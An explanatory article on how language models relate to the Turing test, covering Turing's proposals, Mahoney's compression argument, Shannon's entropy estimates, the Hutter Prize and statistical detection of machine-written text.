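# Text prediction, the Turing test and general intelligence

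## Language models, the Turing test and the question of who passes first

A language model is a neural network trained to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, is a game of written conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a human and an interrogator tries to identify the machine. In the test's first fifty years, few of the people who hoped to build a machine that could pass it thought of using text prediction.

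Would a system built on a language model be the first machine to pass the Turing test, or has one already passed? Learning to continue text might also take a machine a long way toward general intelligence, meaning competence at about human level across most kinds of intellectual task, or it might produce little beyond skill at conversation.

### How a language model continues a text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands or more comes next. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, in a loop called text completion. The program can sample, which means picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always pick the most likely token, which tends to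 produce flat, repetitive prose.

Suppose a writer begins a text with "It was raining, so she took" and continues with "an umbrella to work". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Text so far | Probabilities for the next token | What the person wrote | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was raining, so she took | her 0.40, an 0.25, the 0.20, all others 0.15 | an | 2 bits |
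| … took an | umbrella 0.50, early 0.20, extra 0.10, all others 0.20 | umbrella | 1 bit |
| … an umbrella | and 0.35, from 0.20, to 0.125, all others 0.325 | to | 3 bits |
| … umbrella to | the 0.35, work 0.25, school 0.15, all others 0.25 | work | 2 bits |

A program sampling from the first row would write "her" in four runs out of ten and might follow it with "coat", which would make a good but different sentence.

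In training there is no need to sample, because the next token is already on the page. The training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token the person actually wrote and turns it into a measure of surprise, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 and an eighth costs 3. The average over all N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

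L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss is (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2 bits per token, or about 1.39 nats with natural logarithms. Two bits is the uncertainty of a draw among four equally likely tokens. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower the loss. Had the network given "umbrella" a probability of 0.9, the surprise at that token would have dropped to 0.15 bits and the loss to 1.79. The loss could not drop to zero on ordinary writing, because people have choices about what to write next.

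A network with only this training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question from a geography quiz, it may answer or it may write the next five questions, because both follow such questions in books and on web pages. Developers turn it into a chatbot by post-training, first on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and the training program adjusts it toward those that were rewarded. They also add other components around the model, such as a search tool or standing instructions.

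People use "language model" in both a narrow and a wide sense, which causes confusion when somebody asks whether a language model has passed a test. The philosopher Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, adopts a narrow definition, on which training consists only of string prediction, but for convenience also applies the term to products such as ChatGPT. The experimental paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the same systems as learning from the statistics of language and from reinforcement learning feedback. Hardly any chatbot in public use is a language model by the narrow definition. The wide sense is more useful for asking who passed first. It counts a system as language-model-based if its core was first trained mainly to predict text, whatever its developers added afterwards.

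### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must say which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine, and his criterion is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's place as the machine's rival, and most people since have dropped gender from the game. In their version, called the three-party test, a machine and a human both answer as humans, and the interrogator must pick the human. The two players being questioned are called the witnesses.

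Because the answers are typed, the witness's looks, voice and strength don't affect the test, and the interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's example questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gets an answer that is wrong by a hundred, as a machine posing as a human might. Turing expected the machine to make such mistakes deliberately, since "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He also anticipated sampling in a small way. To imitate an analogue calculator asked for the value of pi, he suggested that a digital computer choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The computer would give the right sort of answer with the right frequency, without having to match the calculator's exact answer.

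Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This was a guess about computing around 2000. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the criterion for passing the test, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, which treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable parameters. Many accounts nevertheless use 30% of interrogators fooled as the pass mark.

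Whether a machine passes can depend on whether it is judged by the forecast or the criterion. Suppose that men playing the original game fool the interrogator 40% of the time. A machine that fools the interrogator 35% of the time then fulfils the forecast but does not meet the criterion. If the men succeed only 20% of the time, a machine that succeeds 25% of the time meets the criterion but does not fulfil the forecast. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists a third way of scoring, in which the machine must beat chance by getting interrogators to pick it as the human in more than half of the games. Turing did not settle the matter, because he fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games.

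Turing returned to the test on BBC radio in January 1952, in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The Turing Digital Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* records the script. In this version, a jury questioned one hidden player at a time. Asked when a machine would stand a chance with "no questions barred", Turing said it would take at least 100 years, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This does not conflict with his earlier forecast, because getting past an average person three times in ten, for five minutes, is much easier than holding out against any line of questioning for as long as the jury likes. Turing still did not want judges who were experts on machines.

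Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the game as a thought experiment that Turing didn't mean people to run, pointing out that he kept changing the players and used the game mainly to argue with critics. That may be right about the rhetoric of Turing's paper. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting for the end of the century and "doing the experiment described", and later researchers have taken that literally.

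### The routes people expected to work

The most direct plan was to write the conversation program by hand. Turing estimated that sixty programmers, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. With no days off, that comes to 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage that Turing thought the game would need. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

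Early conversational programs relied on hand-written rules. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, written in the 1960s, answered typed remarks this way, and ordinary users sometimes took it for something intelligent. This did not amount to passing the Turing test, in which the interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and tries to work out which. Hand-written programs did badly under those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly obvious questions were enough to expose the 1990s entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the test. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at one competition, and some people claimed it had passed. However, the trial was very small, and the character gave the program an excuse for gaps in its English and knowledge.

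A more ambitious school held that programs could not converse without knowledge of the world. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed the brittleness of existing programs on a lack of common sense, the knowledge an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They proposed to write this knowledge down over the coming decade. Even a short sentence could require much work to encode. They counted six readings of "Grebes have small wings", each needing its own entry in the system's formal language. The sentence could be about the wings' length in metres, or their length relative to the wings of other water birds or to the rest of the grebe's body. The sixth reading, the intended one, was that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than a typical water bird's.

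Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-made axioms. Its developers hoped the system would start to learn by reading once it had enough knowledge, but it never did. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), it ultimately took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce some 30 million assertions. For a language model, the sentence about grebes is one more string to predict, so no one has to decide in advance which of the six readings to enter.

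The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected advances in neuroscience to produce machines that could pass the Turing test. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* collects passages in which he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans were growing almost as fast, and that working models of the brain would closely follow the data. He predicted that computers able to fully emulate human intelligence would then pass the test by the end of the 2020s, and he has a wager on that date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. On this view, a machine would pass because it works like a brain, and it would gain language along with the rest of human intelligence.

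Turing preferred to program a child's mind and then educate it, rather than program an adult mind directly. He called this the child machine. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so most of the work would be in the teaching. Rewards and punishments would be part of that teaching, but the pupil would also need a way to receive more information, because rewards and punishments can't convey more information than the number of them given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it.

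Language models resemble the child machine more than they do any of the other plans. They start almost blank, nobody writes their knowledge in by hand, and text gives them very rich feedback, since every token brings a correction. Gonçalves concludes that they support Turing's idea of a simple machine that grows capable through experience, while granting that they learn very inefficiently. Turing, however, imagined a teacher and a pupil, and suggested starting either with objects being "pointed out and named" or with something abstract like chess. His suggestions did not include predicting the next word in an enormous body of other people's writing. In 1951 he also called it cheating to arrange a machine's lessons so that they built it up into a form decided beforehand. How much of today's post-training this objection covers is debatable.

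It was far from obvious that text prediction would be the first approach to pass the Turing test. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers saw it as a possible "mindless path" to general intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judged GPT-3 nowhere near passing the test because it neither perceived nor acted. The encyclopedia left open whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 might pass if connected to senses and a means of acting.

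### What counts as first, and what counts as general

Which system passes first depends on the version of the test, because, as Rapaport says, there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar ones. It also depends on the judges, since a system can pass with those who chat amiably and believe what they are told, yet fail with experts who probe for weaknesses. If convincing 30% of judges in one small contest is enough, Eugene Goostman, which contained no language model, passed in 2014. If the machine must do as well as a human witness over many short games, the early claims belong to language models. Wellyanto and colleagues report that interrogators judged one of these, GPT-4.5 with instructions to play a particular kind of person, to be human in 73% of games. The 1952 version, which bars no questions, is much harder to pass than either. The answer also depends on what counts as a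 language model. A definition limited to base models with nothing added excludes GPT-4.5, while one that covers any system with a text predictor at its core may include a robot.

General intelligence also has several meanings. Turing hoped that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", a standard that compares machines with humans and excludes physical abilities. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without reference to humans. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine that can only converse could largely meet Turing's standard but barely begin to meet OpenAI's, which requires it to get work done without supervision.

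None of the three is the same as passing the test. Turing treated success in the game as enough to show thinking, but not as necessary for it. It can't be necessary, because a machine that refused on principle to lie would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine, however capable it was.

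## Why perfect text prediction would be enough to pass

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued in 1999 that a machine able to predict text perfectly could pass the Turing test. Conversation programs still ran on hand-written rules at the time. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the test with a measurement of how far a program could compress a standard text. He explained his reasoning more fully in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last revised in 2009.

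### From probabilities to answers

Mahoney starts from a probability distribution P over strings. A string is any piece of text, including a whole dialogue, and P(s) is the probability that people would produce the string s. Nobody knows how to write P down, but Mahoney reasons that people must know it implicitly, because their speech and writing follow it by definition, and they can tell at once that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod".

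Now suppose that a machine could compute P(s) for every string. An interrogator asks a question q, and for each possible answer a the machine computes

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The machine then draws an answer at random with these probabilities. Take the question "What did you have for breakfast?" and suppose that people only ever give three answers. The numbers are invented.

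| Answer | P(qa) | P(a given q) |
|---|---|---|
| Toast | 5 in a billion | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 3 in a billion | 0.3 |
| Porridge | 2 in a billion | 0.2 |

P(q) is the sum of the middle column, 10 in a billion. Dividing by it cancels the effect of the question's rarity, so the machine can handle a strange question as well as a common one, provided P is accurate for both.

If people answer a question with "toast" half the time, the machine does too. A human is exactly as likely as the machine to give any particular answer, so the answer carries no information about who is typing. An interrogator who began with a 50% belief that the machine was typing should still be at 50% after that answer and after the next hundred.

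Mahoney assumes for simplicity that the judge and the human witness share the same P and that the judge notices any departure from it. He argues that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will attribute some odd answers to ordinary variation, and if the judge overlooks a wrong answer, it won't count against the machine.

The 1999 paper contains a stronger claim, that passing is easier than predicting perfectly. Mahoney writes L for the human's distribution of answers, M for the machine's and J for the one the judge expects. In his scoring, the machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the human's do:

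H(M, J) < H(L, J), where H(M, J) = −Σ M(x) log₂ J(x)

Suppose the judge knows the human distribution exactly, so that J = L. In the breakfast example, the human's answers have an average surprise of 1.49 bits. A machine that always says "toast" averages 1 bit and wins, even though its distribution is wrong. But this judge checks only whether the answers are plausible. Someone who questioned the machine in several games would notice that it always gave the same answer, and even in one long game, a witness who gave only the most typical answers would start to seem odd. Against a judge who also looks for variety, the machine needs M to be much closer to L.

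### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

Mahoney chose compression because the size of the compressed file measures how good a predictor is. A string with probability p has an ideal code length of log₂(1/p) bits, so likelier strings get shorter codes. This length is the same quantity as the surprise in a language model's loss.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. The program divides the numbers between 0 and 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. It takes the slice of the token that comes next, divides it in the same way among the possible following tokens, and continues to the end of the text. Then it writes down a short binary fraction inside the final slice. In the sentence about the rain, the tokens of "an umbrella to work" had probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The final slice is therefore 1/256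 wide, and about eight binary digits are enough to locate it, matching the 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 bits of surprise. To decompress the text, a second copy of the program makes the same predictions, finds the slice containing the number, reads off the first token and repeats.

Training a language model to lower its loss is therefore training it to compress, as Tommy He (2026) notes in *tufazip*, which describes a compressor built on a neural network.

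Mahoney argues that compression can be a sign of intelligence even though people are bad at it, because they are good at the difficult part, judging which strings are likely. People fail at compression because the sender and the receiver must agree exactly on every probability, and no two people do. Even one person's expectations change from day to day. Programs avoid this problem because the sender and the receiver can run identical copies.

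A compressor can also serve as a predictor, since a continuation that adds few bits to the file must be likely. In practice, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), predictors made from compression algorithms are poor by the standard of current language models, although compressors made from language models are competitive. The paper's main theorem equates good next-token models only with good compressors of a particular kind, called monotone.

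### How well people predict English

If people know P implicitly, an experimenter should be able to get some of it out of them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried this in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and revealed the right character after each wrong guess. The person got 89 of 129 characters right (69%) and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the writer's thought could branch. On another passage, the person guessed each character until they got it right. The first guess was correct for 79 of 102 characters, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

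Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage. The guesser's identical twin, "mathematically, not just biologically identical", would make the same guesses in the same order and could rebuild the text from the counts. This method compresses text the way a language model compressor does, except that a person makes the predictions.

Shannon based his main estimate on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the reader could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From the full set of counts, he calculated that the entropy of English, or the average surprise for an ideal predictor, is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. If all 27 characters were equally likely and independent, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits.

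The range is wide because guesses show how a person ranks the possible letters, but not how likely they think each one is. Suppose a language has two letters and a reader's first guess is right 80% of the time. If the reader is 80% sure of every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If the reader is certain of 60% of the letters and has no idea about the other 40%, they get half of those right by luck and still score 80%, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter.

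Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects bet shares of their capital on the next character at odds of 27 for 1. A player who spreads the money evenly over all 27 characters breaks even, and one who puts half of it on the right character ends up with 13.5 times as much. The growth of the capital therefore measures how much probability the player gave to the correct characters. The entropy estimate is log₂ 27 minus the average number of times the capital doubles per character. For a player who always puts half on the right character, the estimate is 1 bit per character. Teahan and Cleary (1996) report in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* that the method gave 1.25 bits per character on Shannon's Jefferson text.

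Mahoney thinks this estimate is too high, because people overrate unlikely events and waste money betting on them, as they do in lotteries. His paper *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* puts the entropy below about 1.1 bits per character. The best program he tested in 1999 needed 1.86 bits for *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 for a Thomas Hardy novel, so programs were far behind people. He also scrambled the texts by swapping pairs of letters, words or phrases, and found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning as well as spelling. This gave some support to the idea that compressing text further would require understanding it better.

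### Suspicious judges and consistent witnesses

P covers everything people might say, including what they would say to someone testing whether they are human. A training corpus is much narrower. It consists of articles, novels, forum posts and so on, and very little of it resembles this kind of interrogation. In the Turing test transcripts it does include, some of the witnesses are programs, so a perfect predictor of the corpus would sometimes reproduce their blunders. An easy fix is to put a line at the top of the transcript stating that the witness is human, so that the model conditions on the right sort of document.

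The thin coverage is a more serious problem. Because the loss is an average, a model can be badly wrong about a rare kind of text with almost no effect on its loss. If one token in a million comes from a hostile interrogation, and the model uses five extra bits on each of those, its loss rises by only 0.000005 bits per token. But the interrogator can fill the whole game with that kind of text. Mahoney's conclusion still follows from his premise that the machine has the right P for every string, but a low loss on a corpus is not good evidence that a machine meets that premise.

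P also omits the timing of the answers. Turing's imaginary witness took half a minute to add two numbers, and the builders of a text predictor would have to add such pauses separately.

P describes a whole population, but a witness has to be one person. Mahoney's formula keeps the machine's answers consistent because q can be the entire dialogue up to and including the latest question. Suppose half of all people have a dog and half have a cat. A machine that drew each answer afresh from the population might mention its cat and later complain about having to walk the dog. Now suppose 90% of dog owners, and no cat owners, would answer "What does your pet do when you get home?" with "It barks". Under Mahoney's formula, the machine would give that answer with probability 0.45 if this were the opening question, but with probability zero if it had already said that it has a cat.

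So the machine draws its first answer from everybody, its second from the people who would have given the first, and its third from those who would have given both. It becomes a more definite person as the conversation goes on, without having chosen one beforehand. Multiplying the probabilities at each step,

P(a₁ | q₁) × P(a₂ | q₁a₁q₂) × P(a₃ | q₁a₁q₂a₂q₃) × …

gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would have produced the whole series of answers. The transcript is therefore exactly as consistent as people's transcripts are. A judge who knew the human witness personally could still catch the machine, unless the machine also had that person's letters or messages to condition on.

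Perfect prediction means assigning the right probabilities, not guessing every word. The most obvious objection is that even this is out of reach. A machine with finite training data will not be right about every string, and nobody could confirm it if one were, because the true entropy of English is unknown. Some regularities are also too hard for anyone to find. Mahoney's example is a file of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". It has a very short description, but it looks random to someone without the key, who would have to guess the key or break the cipher to compress it. Such failures don't matter in a Turing test, because the judge can't break the cipher either. Passing depends on how large the errors in ordinary conversation can be before a judge notices them, and how quickly the judge does.

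### Learning from words alone

Mahoney regarded it as an open question whether a program could learn a language model purely from unlabelled text, since people learn some facts, such as the colour of the sky, by looking. He argued that if a judge can test for some knowledge in words, a learner can also acquire it in words. A blind person, for example, can learn from others that the sky is blue. Nobody learns to swim or to recognise a particular face from a description, but a judge cannot test those abilities with typed questions.

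Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who founded the Hutter Prize for text compression, takes the same position in the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. He cites Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, and argues that a reader could work out the meanings of words from their relations to other words. After enough descriptions of a white house to the right of a tree, the reader would have a representation of space without having seen a picture.

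Keller is weak evidence for this, because she could touch, taste and smell, and learned her first words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand while she handled the things they named. The general principle is harder to fault, because the judge sees only text. Anything that gives the machine away must be in that text, and P covers all of it. But the principle is about what text could teach, and existing books and web pages leave out much that everyone knows from having a body. A judge might ask which parts of your hand press on the table when you lean on it to stand up. A human witness can try it and see. If nobody has written the answer down, the machine has to infer it from what people have written about hands and tables. We need experiments to find out how well a network can do that, and whether pictures and sound would help.

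### From prediction to action

A perfect predictor of text can hold a conversation, but general intelligence also involves pursuing goals. Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, known as AIXI, connects prediction to pursuing goals. In this theory, the agent and its environment are two programs that take turns sending each other messages, and the environment also sends the agent a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible without knowing how the environment works. According to Mahoney, Hutter proved in 2000 that the agent's best policy is to guess that the environment is running the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far.

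Finding the shortest program that reproduces some observations means compressing them as much as possible. Hutter's example is a sequence of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Someone who recognises the decimals of pi can write a short program that computes them, and so can both compress the sequence and predict the next digit, while someone who sees only noise can do neither. An agent with such a program for its environment can also work out what would follow from each of its possible actions and choose the one that brings the most reward. AIXI adds this step to Mahoney's argument, and it covers any goal in any environment that a computer could simulate, including text.

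No computer can run AIXI. Suppose a program could calculate, for any string, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. You could then write a small program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one that needs at least 10,000 bits. But that small program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Hutter showed that a restricted version, for environments limited to time t and space l, is computable in time proportional to t × 2^l. When l is 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already more than 10³⁰. AIXI therefore supports the view that prediction is central to intelligence in general, but it is not evidence that a network trained on web pages comes close to the ideal.

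### The Hutter Prize

Hutter backed the idea in 2006 with a €50,000 prize fund for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and the amount of text to a gigabyte. A program that beats the record by a given percentage earns that percentage of the fund. Mahoney had argued for a gigabyte because, at one bit per character, it compresses to the billion bits Turing thought a machine would need. A gigabyte is also roughly the amount of language a person takes in and produces in a lifetime.

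The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards totaling about €38,000. The most recent went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024 for reducing the gigabyte to 110.8 megabytes, only 5% below the 2019 record.

None of the winning programs contains a large language model, and the scoring rule explains why. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it:

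total length = log₂(1 / P(text | model)) + length of the model

Without the second term, an entrant could hide the whole gigabyte inside the unpacking program and submit an empty file. Because the term counts every byte of a trained network, a larger network helps only if its better predictions shrink the compressed file by more than the network grew. The prize also bars graphics processors and limits entrants to a single processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory.

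In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern works out the consequences of counting a model's size in its score. Suppose that one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits on every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model needs about 800 terabytes of text to save as much as it adds. On the prize's single gigabyte, it would save 1.25 megabytes while adding a million megabytes of model. Gwern considers the rule an elegant defence against cheating, but concludes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. He proposes scoring programs on future edits to Wikipedia, which can't be memorised because they haven't been written yet. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them.

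The programs that do win use other clever techniques. Orav and Knoll's entry, *fx2-cmix*, reorders the articles, replaces text with codes from a dictionary and applies some simple language processing. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a trained neural component of only 23 kilobytes. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, observes that giving a model a deep understanding of a text increases its size by more than it reduces the compressed text, and that winning systems often exploit Wikipedia's formatting conventions. He doubts that anyone knows how much grammar or meaning these systems have learned.

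A program can use a neural network without having all its weights count toward the compressed size. It starts with a small or untrained network and trains it on the text while compressing it, and the unpacking program repeats the training. This takes a lot of computation, but Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a sister contest with no prize money, allows it. Tommy He's entry grows from a 4.33-megabyte starting network into one with 163 million parameters, and reduces the gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 105.4 megabytes. It takes about a week on two high-end graphics processors, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026). By November 2026, a dozen hybrid programs, none relying on a neural network alone, had beaten that score.

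Hutter estimates from Shannon's lower bound that a human might get the file down to 75 megabytes. The same calculation with Shannon's upper bound gives about 160 megabytes, and the best programs already compress the file to far less than that. Yet these programs are specialised file compressors that nobody would mistake for a person in conversation. The comparison is rough, since about a quarter of the file is markup, tables and links, and nobody has measured how well people predict those. Still, it suggests that the size of one compressed encyclopedia is a poor substitute for the Turing test. Mahoney's original argument also doesn't require the predictor to be small, since an interrogator would judge only its answers.

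### Compression as a measure of ability

Researchers who don't count the model's size as part of the compressed output get a very different ranking. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most effective text compressors. Researchers can then ask whether models that compress better are also more capable.

Huang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character each of a range of language models needed for outside texts, and compared this with the model's average score on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. The relationship was close to a straight line. On each of the coding benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.9 and −1, so models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher. Loss per token isn't directly comparable between models,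 because they divide text into tokens of different lengths. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), which re-examines the relationship for programming, converts loss per token to bits per character by multiplying it by the number of tokens per character.

This is better evidence for Mahoney's idea than the prize produced, because it concerns broad ability rather than one file. But it is still a correlation among models of broadly similar design. Larger networks and more training data improve both compression and test scores, so the straight line can't show that better prediction causes the ability, or that the relationship would hold for a system built differently. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, nonetheless calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence.

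Other papers have adapted the measure. *Information Capacity* (2025) divides the space a model saves by the logarithm of the computation it uses, so a small, efficient model can outscore a large one. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the approach from language models alone to whole agentic systems, including what developers have added to the model.

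## How small the prediction error must be to escape detection

No real model predicts text perfectly, so everything it writes carries some evidence of its origin. A better model leaves less evidence in each token, so an interrogator needs a longer conversation to detect it. One can calculate how much longer using statistics.

### How evidence builds up

Suppose for simplicity that the judge asks no questions and just reads a stream of tokens, which is equally likely to come from a human or a machine. For each token, the judge takes the probability m that the machine would write it at that point and divides it by the probability h that the human would. This is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the machine and a ratio below 1 favours the human. Multiplying the ratios together gives the odds, and it is easier to add their logarithms:

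log-odds that the machine is writing = Σ ln [m(token) / h(token)]

In the breakfast example, people answered "toast", "nothing" and "porridge" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an imperfect machine uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer of "toast" moves the odds to 1.2 to 1 in favour of the machine, "nothing" leaves them alone, and "porridge" moves them to 2 to 1 in favour of the human. When the machine is answering, the judge's log-odds move toward the right verdict by an average of

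KL(m‖h) = Σ m(x) ln [m(x) / h(x)] = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.040 nats

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When the human is answering, the distributions swap roles and the average movement is KL(h‖m), or 0.047 nats here.

The judge keeps reading until the odds are lopsided enough and then gives a verdict. The statistician Abraham Wald analysed this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Its running time is roughly

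tokens needed ≈ required log-odds / divergence per token

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge therefore needs about 300 tokens, or 250 words, to reach those odds. (The average is nearer 270, because about one verdict in 21 is wrong.) If the model improves until the divergence is 0.005 nats per token, the judge needs about 600 tokens. The log-odds rise and fall along the way, so some games end much sooner than others.

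In a three-party test the judge gets evidence from both the human and the machine, so about 150 tokens from each would be enough. The judge can also choose the questions. If the machine's divergence is 0.1 nats per token on one kind of question, a judge who asks only that kind needs about 30 tokens, however good the machine is at small talk.

A practical detector doesn't need to know both distributions exactly, as the ideal judge does. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a program that compares a stream of texts with human-written ones and bets imaginary money that they differ. If a language model is producing the stream, the money grows until the program can declare that the source is a machine, while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

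### From a model's loss to a verdict

A model's cross-entropy loss on human text is the entropy of that text plus KL(h‖m). Anyone who knew the entropy could subtract it from the loss and get the divergence per token.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, offered a way to estimate both parts. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the final losses:

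L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms, together called the reducible loss, shrink toward zero and the loss approaches the floor E. The published constants, for loss in nats per token, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had by itself inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The new fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

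The calculation below is for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built based on their results. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Published constants | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size term, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
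| Tokens for odds of 20 to 1 | 12 | 19 |

Under either fit, an ideal judge would catch Chinchilla within a sentence or two. The two fits give almost the same loss, but their estimates of the reducible part differ by a third, and the number of tokens the judge needs depends only on that part. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on E. If E moves by two standard errors in either direction and the loss stays the same, the judge needs between 14 and 31 tokens.

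### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, ran this calculation backwards to forecast AI progress, a method they called the Direct Approach. They started from the length of text over which a machine should escape detection, worked out the reducible loss this would require, and used the scaling law to find the computing power needed to reach that loss.

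Barnett and Besiroglu call that length the model's k-performance. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's. Hardly any game lasts that long, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, or its bad moves would have exposed it sooner. They sum this up as "indistinguishability implies competence", and they grant that the converse is false, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would. Their method therefore gives an upper limit on the computing power needed to build a competent machine, because other ways of building one may need less than perfecting an imitation does.

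Human judges are worse than the ideal one, so the method includes a slowdown factor s. Each token moves a human judge's log-odds only 1/s as much as it would move the ideal judge's, so the human needs s times as many tokens. Nobody had measured s. An internal poll at Epoch AI, the research group that developed the method, gave a median estimate of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

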